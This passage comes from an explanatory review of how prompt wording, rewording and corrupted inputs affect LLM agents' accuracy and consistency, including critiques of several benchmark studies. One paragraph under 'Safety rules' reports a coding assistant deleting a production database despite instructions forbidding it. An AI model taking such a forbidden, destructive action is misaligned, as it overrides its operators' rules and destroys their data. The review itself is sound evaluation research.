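| Searches for the order twice | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Refers the customer to a colleague instead of issuing the refund | 0.25 | 0.25 |

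The harmless reordering has the largest Levenshtein distance, twice that of the run in which Dana doesn't get her money. These measures can help locate where two runs diverge, but they don't show whether the difference matters. When the lists contain only action types, the measures also ignore arguments, so a refund to the wrong account looks identical to a refund to the right one.

### Raj and colleagues' tests

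Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, developed statistical tests for both outputs and trajectories and applied them to two agents. For outputs, they compare the result on the original prompt with the results on n variants, and average the agreement over every possible pair:

U = 2 / (n(n + 1)) × Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ)

Here yᵢ and yⱼ are two outputs, k is their similarity, and the sum covers each pair once. In the experiments, k is 1 if both runs pass or both fail, and 0 otherwise. If a task has three passes and one fail, three of the six pairs agree, so U is 0.5. This kind of average is called a U-statistic.

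Averaging U over M tasks gives Ū, an estimate of how often two outputs agree. Raj and colleagues test it against perfect agreement:

T = √M × (Ū − 1) / σ̂

σ̂ is the standard deviation of U across tasks. At the usual 5% level, the test rejects perfect agreement when T falls below −1.645.

Any agent that varies at random will fail this test if there are enough tasks. In the 100-task example, two runs of the original prompt agree on 88 requests. Ū is then 0.88, σ̂ is about 0.33 and T is about −3.7, so the test rejects consistency even though the prompt did not change. The test is also largely unnecessary, because a single disagreement disproves perfect agreement. Raj and colleagues found statistically significant inconsistency in every condition of one experiment, but this shows only that the agent's outcomes vary.

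Their trajectory test is better suited to the question. It requires at least two runs on the original prompt and two on edited ones, and computes for each task:

D = (average similarity among original runs) + (average similarity among edited runs) − 2 × (average similarity between original and edited runs)

D estimates the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. If the edit has no effect, D averages zero even if the agent is erratic. The test statistic is √M × D̄ / σ̂, where D̄ is the average of D over tasks and σ̂ is now the standard deviation of D. A large positive value indicates that the edit changed the agent's behavior.

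The same formula would work for outputs. With pass-or-fail results, the expected value of D is 2(p − q)², which is twice the excess flip rate found by rerunning both prompts. Testing outputs this way would have separated the effect of the edits from chance.

#### The experiments

Raj and colleagues tested two agents, Codex with GPT-5 mini and the open-source scaffold OpenHands with Kimi K2. They used 500 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 64 data-transformation tasks from Spider2-DBT and 500 tasks from BFCL, in which the agent chooses a function and fills in its arguments. They ran each prompt three times.

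The researchers edited instructions by paraphrasing them, translating them into another language and back, or adding noise such as typos or irrelevant sentences. They also changed the task environment. In SWE-bench, they moved the bug description from the prompt to a simulated issue tracker, which the agent had to query with a tool. In Spider2-DBT, they reordered or translated column headers and changed date formats. In BFCL, they added decoy functions or required the answer in XML instead of JSON.

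When the instructions were edited, output consistency mostly stayed between about 0.75 and 0.90. This range is hard to interpret without a rerun baseline, because an agent with a 12% rerun flip rate, as in the invented example, would score 0.88 without any edit.

Changes to the environment did more damage. When the fault description moved behind a tool, OpenHands solved only 25.3% of the SWE-bench tasks and its output consistency was 0.605. Raj and colleagues report an uncertainty of ±16.5 percentage points for that accuracy, far more than the roughly 2 points that sampling 500 tasks would produce. On the trajectory scores, where 1 means identical, OpenHands scored 0.931 for the mix of actions and 0.549 for their order, while Codex scored 0.970 and 0.584. Raj and colleagues conclude that each agent chose similar tools but used them in different orders.

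The change to XML hurt OpenHands even more. Accuracy fell to 0.1% and output consistency to 0.345, with trajectory scores of 0.601 and 0.571. Raj and colleagues attribute this to malformed XML, with mismatched tags and missing brackets. The example in their appendix shows a different fault, in which the agent repeatedly called its file editor without a required argument, received the same explicit error each time, and ran out of time after 300 seconds.

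These results show that agents can be brittle, but they are weak evidence of sensitivity to wording because neither change preserves the prompt's meaning. Requiring XML changes the correct output, and moving the fault description adds a step the agent must complete before it knows what the task is.

The trajectory scores also need careful interpretation. On Spider2-DBT, Codex scored 0.96 to 0.98 for its mix of actions and about 0.65 for their order. But almost every action Codex took there was running a command, so its mix of actions could hardly differ between runs. For the same reason, the order score, which is based on Levenshtein distance, mostly reflects how many commands each run contained. For example, a run of 40 commands and a run of 26 would score 0.65.

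Raj and colleagues also tried a version of Levenshtein distance that gives more weight to differences late in a run, when an agent should have settled on an approach. By this measure, Codex's runs on Spider2-DBT appeared to differ early, but they attribute this to Codex's uniform actions. OpenHands used a wider range of actions, and its runs appeared to differ late. Those runs began alike and diverged when the agent first wrote code that referred to the reordered columns.

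In a further experiment, the instructions for 50 SWE-bench tasks were paraphrased three, six or ten times in succession. Accuracy declined gradually as the number of paraphrases increased. The baseline was the majority result of 12 runs on the original prompt, which reduces noise in the baseline but not in the edited runs. If an agent solves a task 80% of the time under any wording, the majority result is almost certainly a pass, but a single edited run will still disagree with it 20% of the time.

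### Checking that a paraphrase keeps its meaning

Some edits in these experiments changed more than the wording. One BFCL task asked for the color codes of navy, purple and maroon, and the edited version asked for navy blue, purple and burgundy. An agent that looked up burgundy would be following its instructions, but the grader would mark it wrong. Another edit turned "When was the Declaration of Independence signed?" into "At what time was the signing of the Declaration of Independence?" In a SWE-bench task, the random typing errors altered a function name in the code example and a character in the software version identifier. Raj and colleagues chose all of these as examples in which the agent passed with the original prompt and failed with the edited one. They acknowledge that paraphrases can change the requirements and that this is difficult to check.

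Even a few such errors can distort the results. If 5 of the 100 paraphrases in the refund example changed the correct outcome and flipped the result, they would account for 5 of the 8 excess points.

A common automatic check compares numerical representations of both versions of the prompt. This is a weak test, because a sentence with one changed color or number still scores as very similar to the original. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.93 between reworded instructions for LLM judges, well above the usual threshold of 0.80. People who compared the same instructions gave them 76 out of 100 for how far they required the same task.

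Entailment is a stricter test because each sentence must follow from the other. "I want a refund for my kettle" implies the vaguer "Please sort out my kettle", but the reverse doesn't hold. Faghih and colleagues combined a two-way entailment check with a language model that judged whether both versions were requests for the same information. They also discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original, to keep trivial edits out of the test. Human reviewers examined about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the checks on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the test set.

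The model that writes the paraphrases also matters. For *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific data analysis, researchers read 50 paraphrases from each of three models. The share that kept the original meaning was 96% for GPT-OSS 20B, 78% for Qwen3 4B and 62% for Gemma 3 27B. At least 94% of each model's paraphrases were fluent, so fluency does not show that a paraphrase is accurate.

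Strict filtering removes unusual wordings along with faulty ones. Faghih and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound on the variation that real users would cause. For agents, the most relevant check is whether the same final state would be correct under both wordings. A person who knows the shop's rules can check this for Dana's request, but a general similarity score doesn't measure it.

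### Testing without an answer key

Computing the accuracy ratio requires knowing the correct outcome of every task. A shop with 50,000 past requests probably doesn't know all of those outcomes, but it can still test whether rewording a request changes the result.

This approach is called metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) traces it to a 1998 report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu, who proposed it for software whose correct output is hard to establish. The tester specifies how the output should respond to a change in the input. For example, a function that squares numbers should return the same value for 7 and −7, and a tester can check this without knowing that the value is 49. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation and is written Rᵢ ⇒ Rₒ, which means that if the inputs satisfy the relation Rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy the relation Rₒ. A test fails when the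 inputs satisfy Rᵢ but the outputs do not satisfy Rₒ.

For the refund agent, the relation could be that two wordings of a request lead to the same refund. One rule then covers all 50,000 requests. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) compares the final state of the system instead of the agent's text or its sequence of actions. For instance, two runs count as equivalent if both end with the same meeting booked, even if one checked the calendar twice. Comparing final states avoids having to judge whether two differently worded replies mean the same thing.

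An edit can also change more than the wording it is meant to test. In Gupta's results, success fell from 96.9% to 88.1% at the strongest level of editing, but that level added irrelevant details and mid-task corrections to the paraphrases, so the drop can't be attributed to wording alone. Each configuration was also run only twice.

In the largest study Terragni describes, researchers ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, using 36 relations. On average, 18% of the tests failed. They examined 937 failures by hand and found that only about 62% were genuine. In some of the others, the edit had changed the meaning, and in some, both outputs were acceptable. If those 937 were typical, the true failure rate would be closer to 11%.

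The method comes from software that normally gives the same output every time, so random variation between runs also causes false alarms. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) includes an "identity" edit that returns the problem unchanged, so any variation under that edit is run-to-run variation. However, the paper's headline stability rates match counts out of 152, which is 19 problems times eight edits, so they appear to average in the identity edit instead of subtracting its variation. One of the eight edits also adds misleading contrasts, which de Zarzà and colleagues acknowledge doesn't strictly preserve meaning.

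Some relations predict a direction of change, so testers can check a planning component without knowing the best plan. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, tested planners that move a simulated robot around a house. One relation is that adding a detour shouldn't shorten the route. One planner took 367 steps to reach a toilet, but only 113 when it first had to head for an intermediate goal, so the first route can't have been the best. Both routes succeeded, so a test that checked only for success would have missed the problem. Across four planners, 31.9% of tests revealed a violation of this kind.

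Metamorphic testing can't fully replace an answer key. In the 100-task example, it would detect the 20 flips but couldn't separate the 8 gains from the 12 losses. It would also pass the 22 requests that the agent got wrong under both wordings, and an agent that refused every refund would have a flip rate of zero.

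## Experiments that reword the task

The simplest test of prompt sensitivity is to reword the user's request, leave every other prompt unchanged and run the whole agent. For the refund agent, this would show whether Dana's choice of words affects her chance of getting her $48 back. The results are easier to interpret when compared with those for single model calls, because a single call has no loop or other components that could increase or reduce the effect.

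### What edits do to a single call

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, edited the questions in eight standard tests and gave them to eight models, with one call per question. Word-level edits include typos, split or merged words and extra spaces. Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or new lines around the prompt. Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase. Other edits are paraphrases written by GPT-4o. An LLM judge checked samples of every kind of edit, and human annotators checked the riskiest kinds. They found that 99.8% of the sampled questions kept all the crucial information.

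The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the most harmful edit of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
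| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level edits lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points. Paraphrases lowered scores by about a point or less for all eight models except GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. These are all worst-case drops, so they overstate the typical loss. The lowest of several noisy scores will usually fall below the baseline even if the edits have no effect.

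Because gains and losses on individual questions cancel out in average accuracy, Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in correctness:

total variance = variance between questions + variance within questions

The brittleness score is the within-question variance divided by the total variance. Within-question variance arises when the model answers the same question correctly after some edits and incorrectly after others. The rest of the total is variance between questions, which arises because some questions are harder than others under any wording. A model that gets half the questions right under every edit and the other half wrong under every edit scores 0, while a model that gets every question right under exactly half the edits scores 1.

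Most of the open-weight models scored around 0.5. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 scored lower, but still above 0.25. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so run-to-run variation inflates these scores, which they treat as upper limits.

### Complete agents on reworded tasks

Rabanser and colleagues tested complete agents, built on 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026, on reworded tasks. They took 165 questions from GAIA, a test in which agents browse the web, read files or run code to find a short factual answer. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which a language model plays a customer who wants to book, change or cancel a flight. They left out another 24 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

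Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task. They told it to imitate real users, with typos, abbreviations, sentence fragments and self-corrections, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of paraphrasing from those of careless typing. They also told it to keep every detail, but it sometimes changed the task. In one published example, the original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a reworded version names Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant. Other rewordings may have lost details, since the only filter Rabanser and colleagues describe removes formatting debris and versions shorter than ten characters.

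Princeton's public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, reports the ratio of each agent's accuracy on reworded tasks to its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the ratios run from 0.66 to 1.00, so the most affected agent kept about two thirds of its accuracy and the least affected kept all of it. An earlier page covering 12 agents, Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA*, had a range of 0.60 to 0.94. OpenAI's o1 scored lowest there. It solved 34.7% of the questions in their original wording, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for that model.

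A low ratio can reflect a small loss if the agent solved few of the original questions. The agent with a ratio of 0.66 solved only 12.9% of them, so it lost about 4 percentage points. Another agent had a higher ratio, 0.77, but lost about 16 points because it had solved 68.5% of the originals. A weak agent can even have a perfect ratio. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists a ratio of 1.00 for that model on τ-bench, where it solved 20.5% of the tasks.

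Readers can compare named agents on both tests using Princeton's *Provider* page for Google's models. Multiplying each accuracy by the share lost gives the approximate number of points lost.

| Model | GAIA accuracy | Ratio | Points lost | τ-bench accuracy | Ratio | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.69 | 14 | 59.0% | 0.83 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.88 | 10 | 80.8% | 0.92 | 6 |
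| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.82 | 9 | 71.8% | 0.79 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.86 | 11 | 82.1% | 0.84 | 13 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lost less. Princeton's *Agent* page for the model gives an accuracy of 62.8% on GAIA, so a ratio of 0.91 means a loss of about 6 points.

The τ-bench figures are less certain because they come from so few tasks. Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page lists an accuracy of 60.3% and a ratio of 0.872. These numbers fit 47 successes in 78 runs with the original requests and 41 in 78 with the reworded ones. A difference of six successes is too small to rule out run-to-run variation.

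#### Wording and tool failures

Rabanser and colleagues contrast these losses with the effect of tool failures. Fourteen of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their GAIA accuracy when tools timed out or returned errors at random. The researchers find it counterintuitive that agents handle real technical failures well but remain vulnerable to superficial rewording.

The failure test may have been mild, though. It triggered a fault on 20% of tool calls, but in the pseudocode in the paper's appendix, the software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The first, second and third retries succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. All three fail 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time, so an error would reach the agent on only about 2% of calls. According to the accompanying text, the agent does the retrying, which would make the test harder. Either way, a reworded request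 affects every run, while many runs would have had few faults or none.

#### Why GAIA might be harder

According to Rabanser and colleagues, rewording the task hurt agents more on GAIA than on τ-bench. They argue that an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, so it usually still picks the right one after slightly misreading the request. On the open web, a slight misreading can lead the agent to run a different search, and later steps compound the mistake.

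This is plausible, but two of their results don't fit it well. GAIA's three difficulty levels range from questions that take one or two steps to questions that take six or more. If later steps compounded the effect of a rewording, the ratio should fall as the questions get longer, but Rabanser and colleagues found no systematic relationship between difficulty and robustness. Both Gemini Pro models also kept slightly less of their accuracy on τ-bench than on GAIA.

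The difference between the tests could also come from faulty rewordings. If a rewording of an airline request leaves out the date, the agent can ask the customer for it, but a GAIA agent has nobody to ask, and the grader accepts only the answer to the original question.

#### Safety rules

Rewording might also affect whether an agent obeys a safety rule. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that tests with reworded instructions would have revealed whether the prohibition held. They counted rule violations on the airline tasks, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping identity checks, but their rewording score measures only whether the agent completed the task. It therefore doesn't show whether violations become more common under a different wording.

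### Rewording compared with changes of layout

Zhang and Guo asked whether rewording a prompt affects agents more than changing its layout. They tested ten models on school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and questions that combine facts from several documents (HotpotQA). Seven of the models have 9 billion parameters or fewer. Each model was tested with two scaffolds, chain-of-thought, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering, and ReAct, in which it alternates between thoughts, actions and observations.

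Zhang and Guo call each combination of model, test and scaffold a cell. Eight extra cells, in which other models wrote the rewordings, bring the total to 68. A model using chain-of-thought takes no actions, so about half of the cells don't test agents. Every run starts from a fresh state, so neither scaffold has lasting memory.

For each kind of edit, the inconsistency rate is the share of questions on which the final answer differs from the same agent's answer to the original question, whether or not that answer was correct. The inconsistency gap compares rewordings with changes of presentation:

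gap = average rate for paraphrases and synonyms − average rate for reordering, layout changes and irrelevant sentences

Suppose paraphrases change 30% of an agent's answers and synonyms change 20%, while the three presentation edits change 15%, 10% and 5%. Rewording then changes 25% of answers on average and presentation edits change 10%, a gap of 15 points.

Zhang and Guo compared two kinds of edit that altered similar amounts of text. The average gap between their inconsistency rates was 19.7 points, and the gap was positive in 64 of the 68 cells. Zhang and Guo ran each original question only once, but run-to-run variation matters less here than in most such studies because it raises both rates by similar amounts and so mostly cancels in the gap.

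The size of the gap is much less certain. The average falls to 11.1 points across the 48 cells without Qwen models, which implies an average of about 40 points in the 20 Qwen cells. A small Qwen model wrote most of the rewordings and another judged whether they kept the meaning, so the design may have contributed to the larger gap in the Qwen cells.

Other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile with its main result. Only four of the 68 cells lacked a positive gap, yet a breakdown of 28 cells from the original panel lists 14 without one. When a model from another family rejudged a sample of the results, the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 cells.

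Zhang and Guo then tested Qwen2.5 14B, which they had kept out of the main experiment, with 200 runs per cell. The gap averaged 1.1 points in the four cells where they had predicted one and 0.4 points in two others. This test had far more data per cell than the main experiment, and its model came from the family that had shown the largest gap, so its result is a good reason to doubt that rewording generally changes answers 20 points more often than changing the layout does.

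#### How far a difference spreads

The study also measured cascade depth, the number of consecutive steps after the first difference that match no later step in the original run. A cascade is shallow if the agent returns to its original path after one unusual step and deep if it never returns.

For Qwen2.5 14B, rewordings led to cascades 0.17 steps deeper than changes of presentation did. In the main experiment, they led to cascades 0.38 steps deeper on GSM8K, but there was no statistically significant difference on MATH or HotpotQA. In its basic form, the measure treats two steps as different whenever their text differs. If the question says "purchased" instead of "bought", the agent will probably write "purchased" in its reasoning too, so a deep cascade may contain the same reasoning in different words. Zhang and Guo also compared steps by how much vocabulary they share. On GSM8K, the difference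 in depth was 0.66 steps when they accepted loose matches. When they required close ones, it fell to 0.24 steps and was no longer statistically significant.

### Why the results disagree

Brittlebench suggests that typos and padding noticeably hurt performance, while paraphrases are mostly harmless. AgentDiff, a study by Zhang and Guo, suggests that rewording hurts performance more than changing the layout does.

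Comparing similar edits resolves part of the conflict. Zhang and Guo didn't test typos, and the nearest equivalent to their layout changes in Brittlebench is padding. GPT-5 lost only 0.8 points to padding but 5.7 to paraphrases, which fits Zhang and Guo's finding that paraphrases did more harm than layout changes. The conflict remains for the six open-weight models in Brittlebench, which lost between 5 and 22 points to padding and almost nothing to paraphrases.

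A single call can produce either pattern, so the difference between agents and single calls may not explain the rest. In the database-query experiment by Zhuo and colleagues, which also used single calls, rewordings did far more harm than typing errors. Human experts had chosen those rewordings, so poor paraphrases are a less likely cause there.

The choice of models doesn't explain much either. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. Its accuracy in Brittlebench didn't change under paraphrases, but it must have shown a positive gap in at least two of its six cells in AgentDiff, because only four cells in that study lacked one.

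#### Who wrote the paraphrases

GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases for Brittlebench, while AgentDiff relied mainly on Qwen2.5 3B, a far smaller model. When the InfiniteScienceGym researchers checked paraphrases by a later Qwen model of similar size, only 78% kept the original meaning. If a fifth of AgentDiff's rewordings had changed the question, and the agents had correctly answered the new one, the inconsistency rate for rewordings would have risen by up to 20 points. The layout changes would not have had this problem because fixed rules produced them. Zhang and Guo filtered the rewordings with a language model, so the true share of faulty ones was probably lower, but even a few could account for much of an 11-point gap.

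The paper's own comparison of paraphrase writers supports the same conclusion. On eight cells, the gaps obtained with Qwen2.5 3B's rewordings correlated at 0.79 with those from Qwen2.5 14B's, but only at 0.34 with those from MiMo-v2.5-Pro's, a model from a different family. Eight cells are too few for a precise estimate, but a gap that reflected only the agent's sensitivity shouldn't depend on which model wrote the rewordings.

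Paraphrases from a strong model may have the opposite bias. Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o could make a question easier by rewording it in more standard language. Harmful and helpful rewordings would then cancel out, and the average loss would be near zero.

#### What the studies counted

Brittlebench measures losses in average accuracy, while AgentDiff counts every changed answer, including a change from one wrong answer to another. Many answers could therefore have changed even where Brittlebench found almost no loss, as in the small Qwen3 model that Faghih and colleagues tested.

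Brittlebench's variance score counts gains and losses on individual questions, but the published scores combine all the edits, so they don't show how much paraphrases contribute. The quality of the paraphrases and the choice of measure are the most likely reasons for the remaining disagreement. To test this, researchers could give the same models both sets of edits, repeat every run, and report both accuracy and changed answers.

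### Whether newer or larger models are less sensitive

Newer models seem somewhat less sensitive, but the improvement is smaller than the rise in accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues describe modest gains in the latest models. In all four comparisons of an older and a newer Gemini model, the newer one has the higher accuracy ratio. The losses in percentage points fell for the Flash models on both tests, but for the Pro models they rose from 9 to 11 on GAIA and fell only from 15 to 13 on τ-bench.

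Across all 15 agents on GAIA, the correlation between accuracy and the accuracy ratio is about 0.4, which could be due to chance with so few agents. The agent that kept all its accuracy solved only 34.4% of the original questions.

Size has a similarly uneven effect in Brittlebench. Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 11.5 points across the four kinds of edit, while the 70B version lost 5.7. Qwen3's average loss was 4.6 points at 4B, 6.6 at 8B and 3.6 at 32B. Claude Opus 4.5 had the smallest average loss, 2.6 points. GPT-5 lost 5.1, more than some of the open-weight models. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason before answering reduced its average loss under three word-level edits only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

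De Zarzà and colleagues conclude that model size doesn't predict robustness and that, within a family, larger models tend to be more fragile. They gave seven models 19 science and mathematics problems in eight versions each. They counted a response as stable if its score changed by less than 0.05 after the problem was edited.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 79.6% stable (30B) | 69.7% stable (235B) |
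| Hermes 4 | 50.7% stable (70B) | 67.1% stable (405B) |
| gpt-oss | 27.0% stable (20B) | 64.5% stable (120B) |

By this measure, the larger model was more stable in two of the three families. By the other main measure, the average size of the change in score, the smaller model was more stable in the Qwen3 and Hermes families but not in gpt-oss. The score is the textual similarity between the response and a reference solution, so a correct solution phrased differently from the reference can score badly. Responses were also limited to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off models that reason at length.

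In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, each model answered in a single call, without tools or a loop, so the results belong with the single-call evidence despite the word "agentic" in the title.

Capable models may also look more sensitive on some measures, because a model that fails nearly every question has few correct answers to lose. Zhang and Guo found a weak positive correlation, 0.32, between a cell's accuracy and its inconsistency gap.

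### Whether agents are more sensitive than single calls

None of these studies compares how much the same model loses on the same reworded tasks as an agent and as a single call. Between studies, the difference is small when the rewordings are similar. The Gemini agents and GPT-5.5 lost between 6 and 14 points on GAIA, and single calls lost 6 to 10 points to Brittlebench's word-level edits. Most models in Brittlebench lost only about a point to paraphrases, but the word-level edits are a fairer match because the GAIA rewordings contained typos and abbreviations. The two studies also used different tasks, and Brittlebench reports the worst edit of each kind, while the GAIA figures average over all the rewordings.

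AgentDiff comes closer to a controlled comparison because it tested the same models with and without actions. The gap in inconsistency between rewording and layout edits was 1.3 points smaller with ReAct than with chain-of-thought, but the standard error was 2.7 points, so there was no detectable difference. The gap measures only whether actions affect sensitivity to rewording more than sensitivity to layout, so it would stay the same if actions increased both equally.

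The tests also gave ReAct few chances to make a mistake or recover from one. Arithmetic problems need few actions, and nothing the agent does changes its environment. The refund agent, by contrast, can look up the wrong order and then pay out money based on it.

Gupta compared a ReAct agent with a Reflexion agent, which adds a step to reflect on its failures and revise its approach. Both used Gemini 2.0 Flash on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. At the strongest level of editing, which changes more than the wording, success fell from 97.5% to 90.0% for ReAct and from 96.3% to 86.3% for Reflexion. Gupta concludes that simpler agents are more robust.

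The percentages are consistent with 80 runs per condition, half of them with injected tool failures. If so, ReAct lost six successes and Reflexion eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reflexion recovered from 67% of the injected tool failures, compared with 81% for ReAct. Each agent encountered only about 50 failures, too few to show that Reflexion's extra component made recovery worse, but there is no sign that it helped.

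## Experiments that change instructions, plans or tool descriptions

Rewording a customer's request tests the whole agent at once, so it can't show which part caused a change in the result. Researchers isolate the cause by changing one input or component and holding the rest fixed. The refund agent's developer could alter only the refund tool's description, then only the planner's instructions, and compare how much each change hurts performance. Most experiments of this kind change the information the agent has as well as the wording of the prompt, so they mainly show how agents handle bad information, and only some measure prompt sensitivity.

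### Corrupting one input at a time

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) altered four inputs: the user's request, the procedure (in practice a rough plan or a note on how to do the task), the context carried over from earlier conversation, and the tool descriptions. Each input was edited in three ways, by removing needed information, adding irrelevant material or introducing an error, for a total of 12 kinds of edit. The invented examples below apply these edits to the refund agent.

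| Input | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User request | Dana doesn't name the item | Dana adds a long story about her kitchen | Dana misspells "kettle" |
| Procedure | The plan omits the 30-day check | The plan includes an old exchange policy | The plan puts the refund before the checks |
| Carried-over context | A summary drops the order number | A summary includes an unrelated complaint | A summary gives the number of another order |
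| Tool description | A required argument is missing | A nonexistent second refund tool appears | The description limits the tool to exchanges |

Ten models attempted 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which requires work across several software applications. Each model ran every task in the Codex scaffold, once unaltered and once with each kind of edit. A language model wrote the edits, and another checked that each one changed a single input, kept the goal and left the task solvable. If an edit removed something essential, a simulated user supplied it when the agent asked.

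| Model | APEX-Agents, clean → edited | Relative loss | Toolathlon, clean → edited | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
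| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 → 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 → 18.7 | 22.1% |

The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents (a relative loss of 21.8%) and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon (26.4%). All ten models did worse on both benchmarks. If the edits had no effect, about half of the 20 scores should have risen, so the overall drop is not due to chance.

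The ranking of models is much less secure, because each clean score comes from only 25 single runs. GLM-5.2 lost 55.6% on Toolathlon, but its clean score was four solved tasks, and the loss would have been about 41% if it had solved three. Chance can't explain DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fall of 41 points on APEX-Agents, though. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scores one point higher on a general index of model capability, lost less than 4. Across the ten models, more capable ones tended to lose less, but the trend was weak and not statistically significant. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), which tested five models in a grid game, found similarly unstable rankings. In some settings, a weaker model beat a stronger one because its strategy suited the uncertainty it faced.

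The most harmful edits differed between the benchmarks. On APEX-Agents, changes to the procedure did the most damage, and irrelevant additions hurt more than omissions or errors. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request stood out as the most harmful edit. An agent can recover from that edit only by finding the information elsewhere or asking for it, so a failure may simply mean that the agent didn't ask.

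Xu and colleagues offer thin evidence for their conclusion that the input an edit changes matters more than the type of edit. They correlated the losses that different edits caused on the same tasks. The average correlation was 0.45 for edits to the same input, 0.37 for edits of the same type and 0.39 for edits that shared neither.

It is hard to say how much of the damage came from wording. The redundant edits come closest to preserving meaning, since they keep every relevant fact, and their effect on APEX-Agents suggests that agents are sensitive to clutter. The editing model's published instructions for the "incorrect" edits specify typos, changed capitals and similar slips that a careful reader could undo. But some of the resulting edits changed the meaning, including one that sent the agent to the wrong kind of legal document.

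APEX-Agents has no earlier conversations to use as carried-over context, so a language model invented one for each task and then corrupted it. Each task had a single clean run and apparently no run with the invented conversation intact, so any loss could come from the corruption or from the added conversation itself. The same uncertainty applies to the procedure wherever the edit added a plan that the original task didn't have.

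### Why a quiet edit can do more harm

For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, Xu and colleagues divided the changes to tool descriptions by how much they altered.

| Edit | Number of edits | Fall in success | Net tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a tool's description | 19 | 21.1 points | 4 |
| Change a tool's list of allowed actions | 6 | 16.7 points | 1 |
| Add a nonexistent tool | 23 | 4.3 points | 1 |
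| Remove a tool | 19 | 5.3 points | 1 |

The smallest edit did the most damage. In one case, a file-reading tool's description was rewritten to say that it could open only certain file types, though the tool still worked. An agent that believes the description never tries the tool on other files, so it never gets an error that would correct the belief. By contrast, an agent that calls a nonexistent tool gets an error, and one that finds a tool missing can look for another way to read the file. This fits the experiment that Wang, Wen and colleagues cite, in which agents reported explicit tool errors far more often than plausible wrong values.

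The explanation is sensible, but it rests on little data. One group had four net failures and the other had one, but the groups contained different tasks, and each task ran only once per edit. The rewritten descriptions were also false, so the result doesn't show that rewording a true description is dangerous. Researchers could test the explanation directly by giving agents the same false description twice, once with a tool that works silently and once with a tool that returns a message contradicting the description.

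Adding accurate information to a tool's documentation can also hurt performance. *DOCSCHISEL* (2026) reports tests that added or removed one documentation field at a time. Marking which parameters are required raised success by 2.5 percentage points in data analysis and 0.75 in calendar management, but lowered it by 5.6 in email management. Several fields helped a ReAct agent but hurt a multi-agent system, or the reverse.

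### Whether the agent calls the tool at all

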